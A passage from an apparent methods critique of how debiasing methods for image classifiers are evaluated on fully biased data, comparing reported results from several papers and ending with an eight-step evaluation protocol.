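|---|---|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 100.0% | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| aligned | conflicting | 97.1% | 4.7% | 93.1% |
| conflicting | aligned | 27.5% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 5.2% | 5.1% | 92.3% |

Models trained the standard way rely mostly on the left colour, while models trained with LfF rely on the right one. A test that varied only the left colour would have made LfF seem to solve the problem, with accuracy rising from 27.5% to 98.6%.

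Seo and colleagues tested methods on CelebA with two biases, but they don't give the exact ratio. LfF raised worst-group accuracy from 46.90% to 51.08%, but its accuracy on faces that followed the training correlations fell from 96.62% to 62.15%. BiasEdit raised worst-group accuracy by more and kept accuracy on those faces at 96.53%.

Correcting one bias can also affect another that wasn't targeted. Ibrahim and colleagues used synthetic images to balance effusion between the sexes, then measured the gap in AUROC between the best and worst age groups on a different collection of X-rays. The gap was 0.087 without synthetic images and between 0.052 and 0.077 with them. The gap shrank least with the generator that changed a patient's age along with the disease, which strengthened the correlation between age and effusion in the synthetic images.

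### Is the benchmark fully biased?

Papers that make claims about fully biased data sometimes also report results from other data. Arora and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 88.26% for BLADE on Waterbirds, compared with 62.39% for standard training and 74.92% for CDvG with LfF. They give no bias-conflicting ratio for this test, and their results with 0% bias-conflicting samples cover only Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ.

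The Waterbirds training set almost certainly contained conflicting images. The comparison includes a version of SelecMix that Arora and colleagues say cannot be used without such images. It also lists 60.3% for standard training and 78.7% for EIIL with a larger network, the same figures that Jung and colleagues quote for ordinary Waterbirds. On Waterbirds-CC, which has no conflicting training images, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of only 7.0%.

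With the larger network, BLADE's worst-group accuracy is 91.83% and its unbiased accuracy is 91.74%. A single classifier can't do better in its worst group than on average, so the figures must come from different checkpoints or contain a mistake. In their summary, Arora and colleagues also describe a lead of about 18 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 as "under the worst group setting". That lead is based on unbiased accuracies at a ratio of 0%, which support a claim about full bias but not about the worst group.

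Even a training set reported to have 0% conflicting images needs checking. Arora and colleagues made their fully biased sets by deleting the conflicting images from sets that had 0.5%. This removes every conflicting digit, because researchers chose the colours themselves, but for photographs it depends on the accuracy of the annotations. If 0.5% of 20,000 faces had the wrong gender recorded, about 100 conflicting faces could remain. On the digits, 0.5% conflicting images was enough to triple standard training's unbiased accuracy.

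Deletion also makes the problem easier than it may be in practice. The deleted photographs come from the same collection as the rest, so they probably differ from the training images mainly in the missing combination. In contrast, if a hospital takes X-rays only after treatment, the untreated patients missing from its data may also be at an earlier stage of the disease. If researchers chose a method's settings before deleting the conflicting images, those images have still influenced the result.

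### Equal access to pretrained models

Starting weights can matter as much as the debiasing method. Arora and colleagues started their Waterbirds networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Seo and colleagues used random weights. With 5% conflicting images, Seo and colleagues' standard training classified 46.00% of the conflicting birds correctly. Arora and colleagues' standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 62.39%, so it classified at least that share of the conflicting birds correctly. The experiments differed in other settings too, but this gap of at least 16 points before any debiasing is larger than many reported gains from debiasing.

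BiasEdit and its baselines used the same classifier and starting weights, but only BiasEdit had access to LLaVA and Step1X-Edit. When Seo and colleagues replaced these with older models, accuracy on BFFHQ fell, so some of the improvement comes from the quality of the pretrained models. A fair comparison would include two more baselines: LLaVA classifying the test images directly, and a simple classifier trained on the biased data using a pretrained model's image features.

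### A protocol

1. State the bias-conflicting ratio for every result and explain how the dataset was made. Check a random sample of the training images for leftover counterexamples.
2. List all outside information, including pretrained weights, class names, target images and human judgements. Give the baselines the same information where they can use it.
3. Fix the settings and the rule for choosing a checkpoint before looking at any conflicting test images. Report the last checkpoint as well.
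4. Report accuracy for every group, including all combinations if there are several biases. Use more than three runs, since with three a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean.
5. Test at 0% and at a few higher ratios, keeping the number of training images the same.
6. Have an independent classifier and a person check a random sample of the generated images, and report how often the bias feature changed while the intended feature survived.
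7. Compare with a training set of the same size whose extra images leave the correlation unchanged. If the method uses edited counterexamples, run some aligned images through the editor too.
8. Swap the roles of the two features, so that colour becomes the label and shape the bias, and run the method again. If it works only when the bias is easier to learn, the second result will show it.
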